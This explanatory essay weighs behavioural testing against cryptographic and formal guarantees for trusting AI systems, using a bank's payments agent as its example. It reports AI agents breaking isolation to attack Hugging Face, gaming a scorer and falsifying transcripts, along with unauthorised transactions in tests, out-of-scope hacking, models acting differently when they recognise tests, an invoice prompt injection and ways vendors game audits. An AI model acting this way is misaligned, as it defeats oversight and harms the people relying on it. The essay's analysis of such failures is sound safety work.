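# Behavioural evaluation versus cryptographic and formal guarantees as bases for trusting AI systems

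## What counts as a reason to trust an AI system?

Most people and firms that rely on an AI system did not build it and cannot check its work item by item, so they need evidence that it will do what they want. They can observe its behaviour, either by testing it before release or by recording what it does in use. They can also ask for a guarantee, which may be a mathematical proof about the system's software or learned parameters, or a cryptographic record that ties an output to the model that produced it. Computer scientists were already arguing over testing and proof in the 1960s. The question is harder to settle for large language models, because they learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and nobody writes their behaviour down line by line.

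Suppose a bank leases a payments agent from an outside vendor. The agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read invoices, match them to purchase orders and send payment instructions to the bank's ledger. It runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor keeps the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, as a trade secret. The vendor's test results look good, but the bank's risk officers want answers to five questions before the bank connects the agent to live accounts.

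- Is the model now answering the same one that the evaluators tested?
- Can the agent pay an account that the bank has not approved?
- Will it act well in cases that nobody foresaw?
- Did the vendor train it on the data that the vendor declares?
- Who can read the bank's records once the agent has them?

No single piece of evidence settles all five. A long run of clean test results is evidence about how the system will handle unforeseen cases, but not about who reads the records. A cryptographic proof might establish that the model is the one the evaluators tested without showing whether that model is any good.

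### Conduct, process and people

Whether the agent can pay an unapproved account and how it handles unexpected situations are questions about the system's behaviour. Which model is running and where its training data came from are questions about the process that produced the system and now runs it. Who can see the bank's records depends partly on that process, because the design of the servers limits access, and partly on the people who operate them.

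*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document on checking remote computers, distinguishes trust, which is a choice someone makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. The bank can trust an untrustworthy agent or reject a trustworthy one. Evidence is supposed to make the bank's trust match the agent's trustworthiness.

In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) separates interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust, such as trust in a friend, rests on the person's morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers will behave reliably, and laws and security technologies sustain it. Social trust scales much better. A borrower once needed a personal relationship with a banker, but now an algorithm decides on the loan. Schneier worries that people confuse the two kinds of trust and treat corporations as friends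 when they are services, and that fluent AI systems will make this mistake easier. A bank's staff may like a vendor's engineers, and its AI agent may write courteous messages, but a contract with penalties and a strict limit on who can log in to the servers are better reasons to rely on the system.

Schneier's distinction between interpersonal and social trust is not quite as clear as he suggests. He counts reputation as interpersonal, but his own example of trust between strangers, Uber drivers and their passengers, depends partly on star ratings, which are reputation collected by a company at scale. A vendor's standing with other banks works in much the same way, so it is some reason to trust the vendor.

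He also argues that the law should bind the people and companies behind an AI system, because some human is always responsible for what it does. The computer scientist Sifakis (2026) gives a reason in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*: people trust one another partly because anyone who breaks the rules is liable and may face punishment, and it makes no sense to jail a machine. If the payments agent sends money to a fraudster, the bank's recourse is against the vendor.

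### The terms of evidence

Behavioural evidence is what people learn about a system from its outputs and actions, in tests or in use. An evaluation is a planned test, usually before release. Monitoring is the inspection of a system's inputs, outputs and actions while it is in use. The bank gathers behavioural evidence when it runs ten thousand old invoices through the agent and counts the wrong payments, and again when a clerk reviews the payments the agent made on Tuesday. How much confidence a given count justifies is a statistical question.

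A specification is a precise statement of a property a system should have. "The agent never sends money to an account that is missing from the approved list" is nearly precise enough to be one, unlike "the agent acts prudently". Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, or a mathematical description of it, meets a specification for every case the proof covers. The bank might ask for such a proof about the small program that compares each payment instruction with the approved list, which is far easier to verify than the language model. Any proof method the bank accepts must be sound, meaning that the method never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated, tiny probability.

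The remaining terms come from cryptography and hardware security. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes the contents of a file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) says a commitment must be hiding, so that the value leaks nothing about the file, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly pass off a different file under the same value. The vendor could publish a commitment to the agent's weights on the day of the evaluation, and the bank could check later answers against it.

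A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor could use one to show that the committed weights produced a particular payment instruction without revealing the weights. Luck and colleagues describe the same arrangement for an insurer whose customers want to know that only the certified model decided their claims.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which code and data it has loaded. It often comes from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out a design in which the statement includes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model's weights and code, so users can check that they are dealing with the audited model. Birkholz and colleagues include a bank system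 that refuses to transact with unverified machines among their opening examples. The bank's ledger could likewise reject any instruction from a machine without a valid attestation. The bank would then have to trust the chip's maker, which a zero-knowledge proof does not require.

### Honest and dishonest vendors

A threat model describes what an opponent wants and is able to do. Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Here the vendor is the prover, and the verifier is the bank or an auditor it hires. Birkholz and colleagues call whoever acts on the verifier's finding the relying party. A bank that leaves the checking to an auditor is a relying party, and it has to trust the auditor as well.

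How strongly a document supports trust in an AI system depends on the threat model. An honest vendor can still make mistakes, such as deploying last month's version or leaving invoices in foreign currency out of the test set. The vendor's own logs and change records are then excellent evidence, because nobody has doctored them. If the vendor is dishonest, those records are very weak evidence, and the bank needs something that the vendor could not have produced, or would have had only a tiny chance of producing, if the claim were false.

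In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four assurance levels for audits of the leading AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors spend some weeks to a few months on the audit and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they gather their own evidence over months and can catch negligence, sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The third level, with full access over several years, should expose most concealment. Only the highest level, which uses hardware attestation and formally verified logging tools, aims to rule out deception by a well-resourced company. The cost rises from a loosely estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level to several million dollars a year for the upper two. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third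 level very difficult at best and the highest infeasible. Auditors therefore could not yet fully provide the assurance needed by a bank that fears outright fraud by its vendor.

Strong cryptography also does little to help when the threat model leaves out one of the prover's moves. Luck and colleagues studied audits in which the provider sees the test data before committing to a model. Such a provider can forge its training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the audit set and badly elsewhere. In one of their experiments, a model passed an accuracy audit at over 99% and then scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The proofs remained valid, and the commitment ensured that the deployed model was the audited one. But the proofs covered accuracy on one fixed dataset, while the auditor wanted to know about accuracy in general. The researchers judged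 six of the nine published schemes they examined to be at least partly vulnerable, some of them only if the auditor uses public data. They propose testing on data that are independent of the model and its training set. The bank can do this easily by choosing the test invoices after the vendor has committed to the weights.

Some vendors would cheat only if it paid, perhaps by quietly answering with a smaller and cheaper model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a check designed for such vendors. Full cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. The paper's protocol samples parts of the computation instead, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but weakens soundness. A single cheat may go undetected, but repeated queries raise the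 odds of detection, and a vendor who faces penalties has reason not to try. This tradeoff seems reasonable for routine invoices, but it is a poor one where a single false answer could move a very large sum.

### How far a claim reaches

Claims about an AI system also differ in how much they cover. The narrowest claims are about a single run, such as the claim that a model with specific weights produced a specific instruction when given a specific invoice. A vendor's proof of this claim doesn't show that the instruction was right, because the proof would be equally valid if the model had misread the invoice.

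Wider claims cover all inputs in a stated set. One such claim is that the checking program rejects every instruction naming an account outside the approved list. The bank should check carefully which inputs the set leaves out. If the agent can also pay through an older interface that bypasses the checking program, the proof remains valid but does not prevent payments to unapproved accounts.

The bank's question about unforeseen cases calls for the broadest kind of claim, one about all future conduct. Nobody can list those cases in advance, and the system itself may change, since vendors adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A proof also needs a definition of good conduct, which can be hard to state. Sifakis distinguishes systems whose correct output has a mathematical definition,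 such as a chess program, from systems whose output needs human interpretation, most clearly language models. The payments agent has tasks of both kinds. Whether an account number is on a list has a definite answer, but whether an invoice looks suspicious enough to hold back is a matter of judgement.

### What testing shows, and what inspection misses

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) made the classic statement on testing, that it can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, and at tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes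 of critical ones.

The more components a system has, the less likely the whole system is to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p^N, so a system with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

The remark is slightly too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a tester who tries every member of a finite set of inputs has proved the program correct for that set. A program whose result depends only on a three-letter currency code has 17,576 possible inputs, and the bank could run them all in an afternoon. The bank could not test every possible input to the agent, which reads free text.

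Dijkstra concluded that nobody can show a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box, so one has to look at its structure. In his working paper *Structured programming*, he argued that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. He knew that such a proof also requires assumptions about the machine that executes the program, and he wanted programmers to state them. Sifakis thinks neural networks cannot be proved correct this way because their structure is too opaque, and that testing can only refute claims about their behaviour. Researchers have proved narrow properties of some networks from their weights, so he overstates the case, but his description is fair for large language models.

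Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that reading a program's source code may not reveal what the program does. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), concerns the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code a machine runs. He first altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a back door that accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He compiled this version, installed the resulting binary and deleted the alterations from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced a compiler that still added the back door to the login program.

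Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. A doctoral dissertation, cited in a note to an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture, describes a countermeasure to the attack. His point still applies to the bank, which might read every line of the vendor's training code and learn little about the weights now running on the vendor's servers. Schneier observes that modern machine-learning systems do not have source code in the way conventional software does.

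In *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, the technology journalist Coffee (2004) took a more practical lesson from the lecture, which was to treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. The bank can do this without the vendor's help by setting a daily payment ceiling in its own ledger software, which the agent cannot access.

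## How much can watching a system's behaviour show?

A payment ceiling limits how much the agent can lose in a day, but the bank also wants to know how often the agent will go wrong within that limit. The obvious way to find out is to watch the agent work.

Watching has one great advantage over proof because nobody has to define good work in advance. A clerk who sees the agent pay the same invoice twice, under two slightly different reference numbers, knows something is wrong even if no rule in the bank's manual covers it.

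Behavioural evidence also covers the whole system in its working environment. When the bank runs an invoice through the agent, the result depends on the model, the text-extraction software, the network connection and the ledger, and a fault in any of them can show up as a wrong payment. A proof usually covers less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may not match the real thing. They expected better techniques to reduce mistakes in proofs, but not to remove this mismatch.

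Tests can also reveal failures that nobody had imagined. Suppose a supplier writes a request for payment to a new account in the notes field of an invoice, and the agent obeys it. If nobody at the bank had thought of this, no specification would forbid it, but a clerk reviewing the day's payments could still catch it. However, serious failures are rare, so learning anything about them takes a great many observations.

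### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has the same unknown probability p of paying wrongly on every invoice, and the result on one invoice has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets n invoices right in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the bank sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

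(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is very close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than one time in twenty, so the bank can take 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence. The probability that the agent's rate is below this limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the bank believed before the test.

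If the agent handles all of the bank's 10,000 old invoices correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a bank that pays 20,000 invoices a day could still make six wrong payments daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the bank would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a model that people use a billion times a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

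One wrong payment in 10,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 in 10,000, and a second raises it to about 6.3. The true rate may be much lower than the limit. A perfect agent and an agent that fails once in a million invoices will both nearly always pass 10,000 tests, so that many tests are too few to distinguish them reliably.

The calculation depends on two assumptions that are easy to break. The first is that the trials are independent. If the bank's 10,000 invoices come from 50 suppliers, each with its own template, then a template that the agent reads correctly yields 200 nearly identical passes. In the worst case, the bank has effectively run 50 trials, and the limit is about 6%.

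The other assumption is that the test invoices come from the same mix as the invoices the agent will handle later. Littlewood and Strigini called it a truism that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Last year's invoices contain no examples of a fraud invented this spring. Fraudsters also choose their invoices to fool the agent, so results from a random sample of honest invoices are little help in predicting how it will handle fraudulent ones. And a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only in the test.

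### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers faced this calculation long before language models existed. Critical systems in civil aircraft are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini did not think this excessive, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

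Also in 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test for this level of reliability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested simultaneously.

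Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement still leaves a long wait, because the frequent bugs appear first, and each later one takes longer to find and matters less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which six stages of repair cut one program's chance of failing on a given input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend had continued, the program would have reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

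Redundancy looks more promising, although the models' errors probably would not be independent. The bank could send every invoice to three models and pay only when two agree. If each model erred independently on one invoice in a million, two would err together on only about three in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input is evidence that the next version will fail there too. For example, a smudged scan of a handwritten invoice is likely to confuse all three models.

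The best-known modern version of the argument is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer.

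In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) replied that testers should perhaps count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and air bags already stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will have them too. From RAND's graph, he estimated that counting crashes would require about a million miles, or 100 cars each driving 10,000 miles in a year. Kalra and Paddock had accepted that a few million miles could be enough to test safety on crashes and injuries. These minimum figures assume no crashes at all, but Google's test fleet had already had 11, mostly minor, in about 1.3 million miles.

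Bishop's reply is good if a driverless crash is about as likely to be deadly as a crash by a human driver. The bank can similarly count small errors, such as a wrong reference number that a clerk corrects, because they are much more common than ruinous payments. This method works less well for fraud, because an agent that a criminal has fooled may make no small mistakes first.

The bank is also in a much better position than the aircraft maker. Butler and Finelli had in mind flight software that processes ten inputs a second, so their target allowed fewer than three failures per quadrillion inputs. Nobody needs a payments agent to be that reliable. The vendor can also run many copies of the agent at once, so testing it on 3 million invoices would be expensive but possible.

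Two decades after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the procedure for marking the answers is correct. The bank would need 3 million invoices with known correct treatments. If its answer key contains one mistake per 100,000 invoices, the test cannot support a claim of one failure in a million.

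### Adding what the bank already knows

The rule of three uses only the test results. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believed beforehand and updates it with the results. In their model, an observer who starts out knowing nothing and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failure should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to its surviving a further time t. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a one-in-eleven chance of another 10,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of another billion.

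An observer with good prior evidence can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to claim an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. That person must have essentially the same confidence in the system before the test begins.

A vendor's track record provides limited prior evidence about a new product. If n earlier products all met the standard and the new one is of the same kind, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it also meets the standard at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. A new language model may not resemble its predecessors closely enough to count as the same kind of product.

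In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on the probability that a program has no faults. They argued that good engineering practice and proof are evidence for this perfection, and not directly for any particular failure rate. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that the small program that compares payments with the approved list is perfect, and a 50% chance that it fails once in 1,000 instructions. After 5,000 clean trials, the probability of perfection rises above 99%. But if the alternative to perfection is one failure in a million, the same trials leave the probability almost unchanged. Perfection is hardly worth considering for the language model, because the model samples its answers from a range of possibilities and bad answers often keep some small probability.

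Engineers still disagree about how far to rely on such numbers. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, while another standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about a program's development because its writers lacked confidence in the methods, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Some readers took the 1993 arguments to mean that nobody can validate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such limit, and that the lowest rate anyone can validate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

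Very low estimates of accident probability still deserve suspicion. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that the intensive and expensive analyses supporting them are often wrong, and he did not attribute this to bad intent.

### Forecasting rare failures

The rule of three counts each test as a pass or a fail and doesn't account for how close a pass came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which the researchers call its elicitation probability. If the agent handles an invoice correctly 499 times and wrongly once, the invoice's estimated elicitation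 probability is 0.2%. An ordinary test, which runs the invoice once, would almost certainly record a pass.

The method uses the riskiest queries in a sample. The researchers convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p, and rank the queries by score. In a sample of 1,000, they treat the highest score as one reached once in 1,000 queries, and the second highest as one reached once in 500. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect the logarithm of these frequencies to fall in a roughly straight line as the scores rise. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a frequency of, say, once in 90,000 queries. Converting the score at that point back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst query among 90,000.

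To test this, they took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write many queries asking how to make them. They measured how likely each query was to draw out a particular harmful answer from four Claude models, two of which had not been through the later training. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries was to draw out such an answer.

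The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A minority of very bad forecasts presumably accounts for much of this error, since 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

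A second, less extreme experiment used multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind that turn a general model into a sales or medical assistant, and asked whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts from a small sample of these instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points when predicting the highest probability of a bad choice. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it does when it has real work and tools.

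Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. In Jones and colleagues' data, the total risk could be high even when no query had a high elicitation probability.

The bank could use the method by running 1,000 invoices a few hundred times each and looking at the ten worst. The result could show that failures are likely at a scale the bank has not tested, but it would not be a sensible basis for a contractual failure rate.

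The researchers acknowledge that this method has limits. They assumed that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries, but attackers adapt. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would require six. If a failure depends on something missing from the sample, such as a particular phrase in the notes field, the ten highest scores may give no indication of it.

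### Testing where the losses are

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, gives a theoretical reason to worry about such gaps. The result concerns tasks with a very large number of possible states, called D in an earlier version of the work (Nayebi, 2025, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*). D often grows exponentially with the length of the input. An invoice with just 40 yes-or-no features has more than a trillion possible states. Nayebi finds that when D is large, a finite sample systematically under-covers rare states with high losses. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measured objective without doing what people wanted, is then inevitable somewhere in the task space.

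The claim is about the task space as a whole, and the bank may never meet the states in question. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the safety-critical parts of a task instead of covering everything evenly, is more useful to the bank. Suppose 1% of invoices ask for payment to a newly changed account, as a fraudster's would. A random sample of 3,000 invoices contains about 30 of these, and if the system handles all 30 correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate for such invoices is just under 10%. If the bank instead uses all 3,000 trials on changed accounts and again finds no failures, the limit falls to 0.1%. But the bank has to know in advance which invoices are dangerous, which takes some of the foresight that testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

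### Records of a system in use

Monitoring covers the real work, so the bank no longer has to guess what mix of invoices the agent will face. Observations also accumulate quickly, since an agent that handles 20,000 invoices a day gets through 3 million in 150 days. But the bank learns about failures only from payments it has already made, and only if someone checks them. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use as a running measure of how close a model is to some bad behaviour. Monitoring also produces false alarms, and part of the burden falls on the people whose records the bank examines.

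Detailed records can reveal behaviour that a test score would miss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

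OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. The transcripts also showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task but took part, partly because they expected it to help the group.

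This happened during an evaluation, but the scores alone would not have explained it. Testing one agent at a time would have missed it too, because the behaviour depended on hundreds of agents working together, some of which gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. OpenAI required the agents to stay isolated, but no one could have predicted what they would do next just from knowing that the isolation had failed.

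The reconstruction is strong evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could examine and could redact non-public information, though they reported that, apart from the exceptions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

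Records also leave open how a system would behave in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier wanted investigators to ask whether agents would have been willing to do something worse under different conditions. This investigation did not cover that question, and answering it would probably take new experiments.

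The investigators began work more than two weeks after the attack ended. A bank that reviewed its payments that slowly would learn in detail how it had lost its money, but too late to prevent the loss. It would also need to protect its records from the agent, because the agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The bank's clerks should therefore check payments against the ledger's own entries, which the agent cannot alter, rather than the agent's account of what it did.

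## When does good behaviour under observation fail to predict later behaviour?

The bank can check in the ledger that the agent paid correctly last month, but it wants to know whether the agent will do so next month. A good record can mislead for four reasons. The real work may differ from the test. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The vendor may deploy a different model from the one it showed the auditor. The model may also contain a hidden trigger, an input that switches on bad behaviour and never appears in the test.

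Even when the vendor is honest, a model can behave well under observation and differently later because the tests were unrepresentative or the model recognised them. Substituted models and planted triggers usually involve a dishonest vendor, although vendors also mix up versions by accident.

### When the work differs from the test

Limits such as the rule of three hold only if the test invoices come from the same mix as the live ones. The agent's instructions and the software around it must also match, because small changes in either can have large effects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes tests in realistic workplace software that gave models chances to make unauthorised transactions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 38.0% of the time, but only 7.4% of the time once its instructions explained when to stop and ask the user.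 GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI made these tests hard on purpose, so the rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. But a bank that tested an agent with such instructions and then deployed it without them could see more unauthorised transactions than its tests predicted.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar effect when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

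One way to narrow the gap is to build tests from real transcripts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used a grading model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, they made the same measurements on real traffic and compared the results.

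The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, got 7 right. The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than a forecast that every rate would stay the same, though it was more accurate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browsing tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

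Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The bank should therefore take at least as much care over copying its ledger and text-extraction software as over choosing representative invoices. Fraud is probably an exception, because fraudsters, unlike ordinary chat users, adapt what they submit to defeat the model.

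This method also misses rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, puts the detection limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. At a bank that pays 20,000 invoices a day, an agent that failed on one invoice in 200,000 would make a wrong payment about every ten days.

### When the model recognises the test

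Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may still act as it otherwise would. Researchers have good measurements of this ability, but the evidence about its effects on behaviour is much less clear.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether it probably came from a test suite or from a working product. The researchers choose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one can work badly on another. The transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as an evaluation.

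The study reports results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

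The models' judgements depend partly on writing style. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts from all six, and every judge rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Because the benchmark asks models directly to identify tests, Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how well models do so unprompted. A model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly. They did not measure whether any model acts on what it recognises.

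Smaller models are worse at recognising evaluations. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. On a set of chat transcripts from earlier research, 24 models beat chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

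Much of this ability came from recognising what tests look like. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which exam-style formatting no longer indicated an exam, the best score fell to 0.622. One model, Gemma 2 9B, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the score expected from guessing.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stressed that the situation was real. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt raised the stakes, not only when it mentioned a grader. The framing had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons with the original request. The largest rise in a single model's compliance was 30 percentage points, when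 the prompt called the situation hypothetical. The largest fall was 44 points, when the prompt mentioned a grader or stressed that the situation was real.

The models that were best at spotting tests were the least affected by these framings (rank correlation −0.79). Nayan and colleagues checked 15 links between measures of awareness and its effects, and only this one was significant. A single "awareness score" is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a model's test results. The experiment has an important limitation, though, because telling a model that it is being tested is different from the model working that out for itself.

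Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied cases where a model suspected a test without being prompted to. They took 55 harmful requests that had most often led the open model Qwen3-32B to mention testing, collected 500 answers to each, and used another model to classify the reasoning Qwen wrote before answering. Qwen refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when the reasoning suggested a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it suggested that the user was testing its safety.

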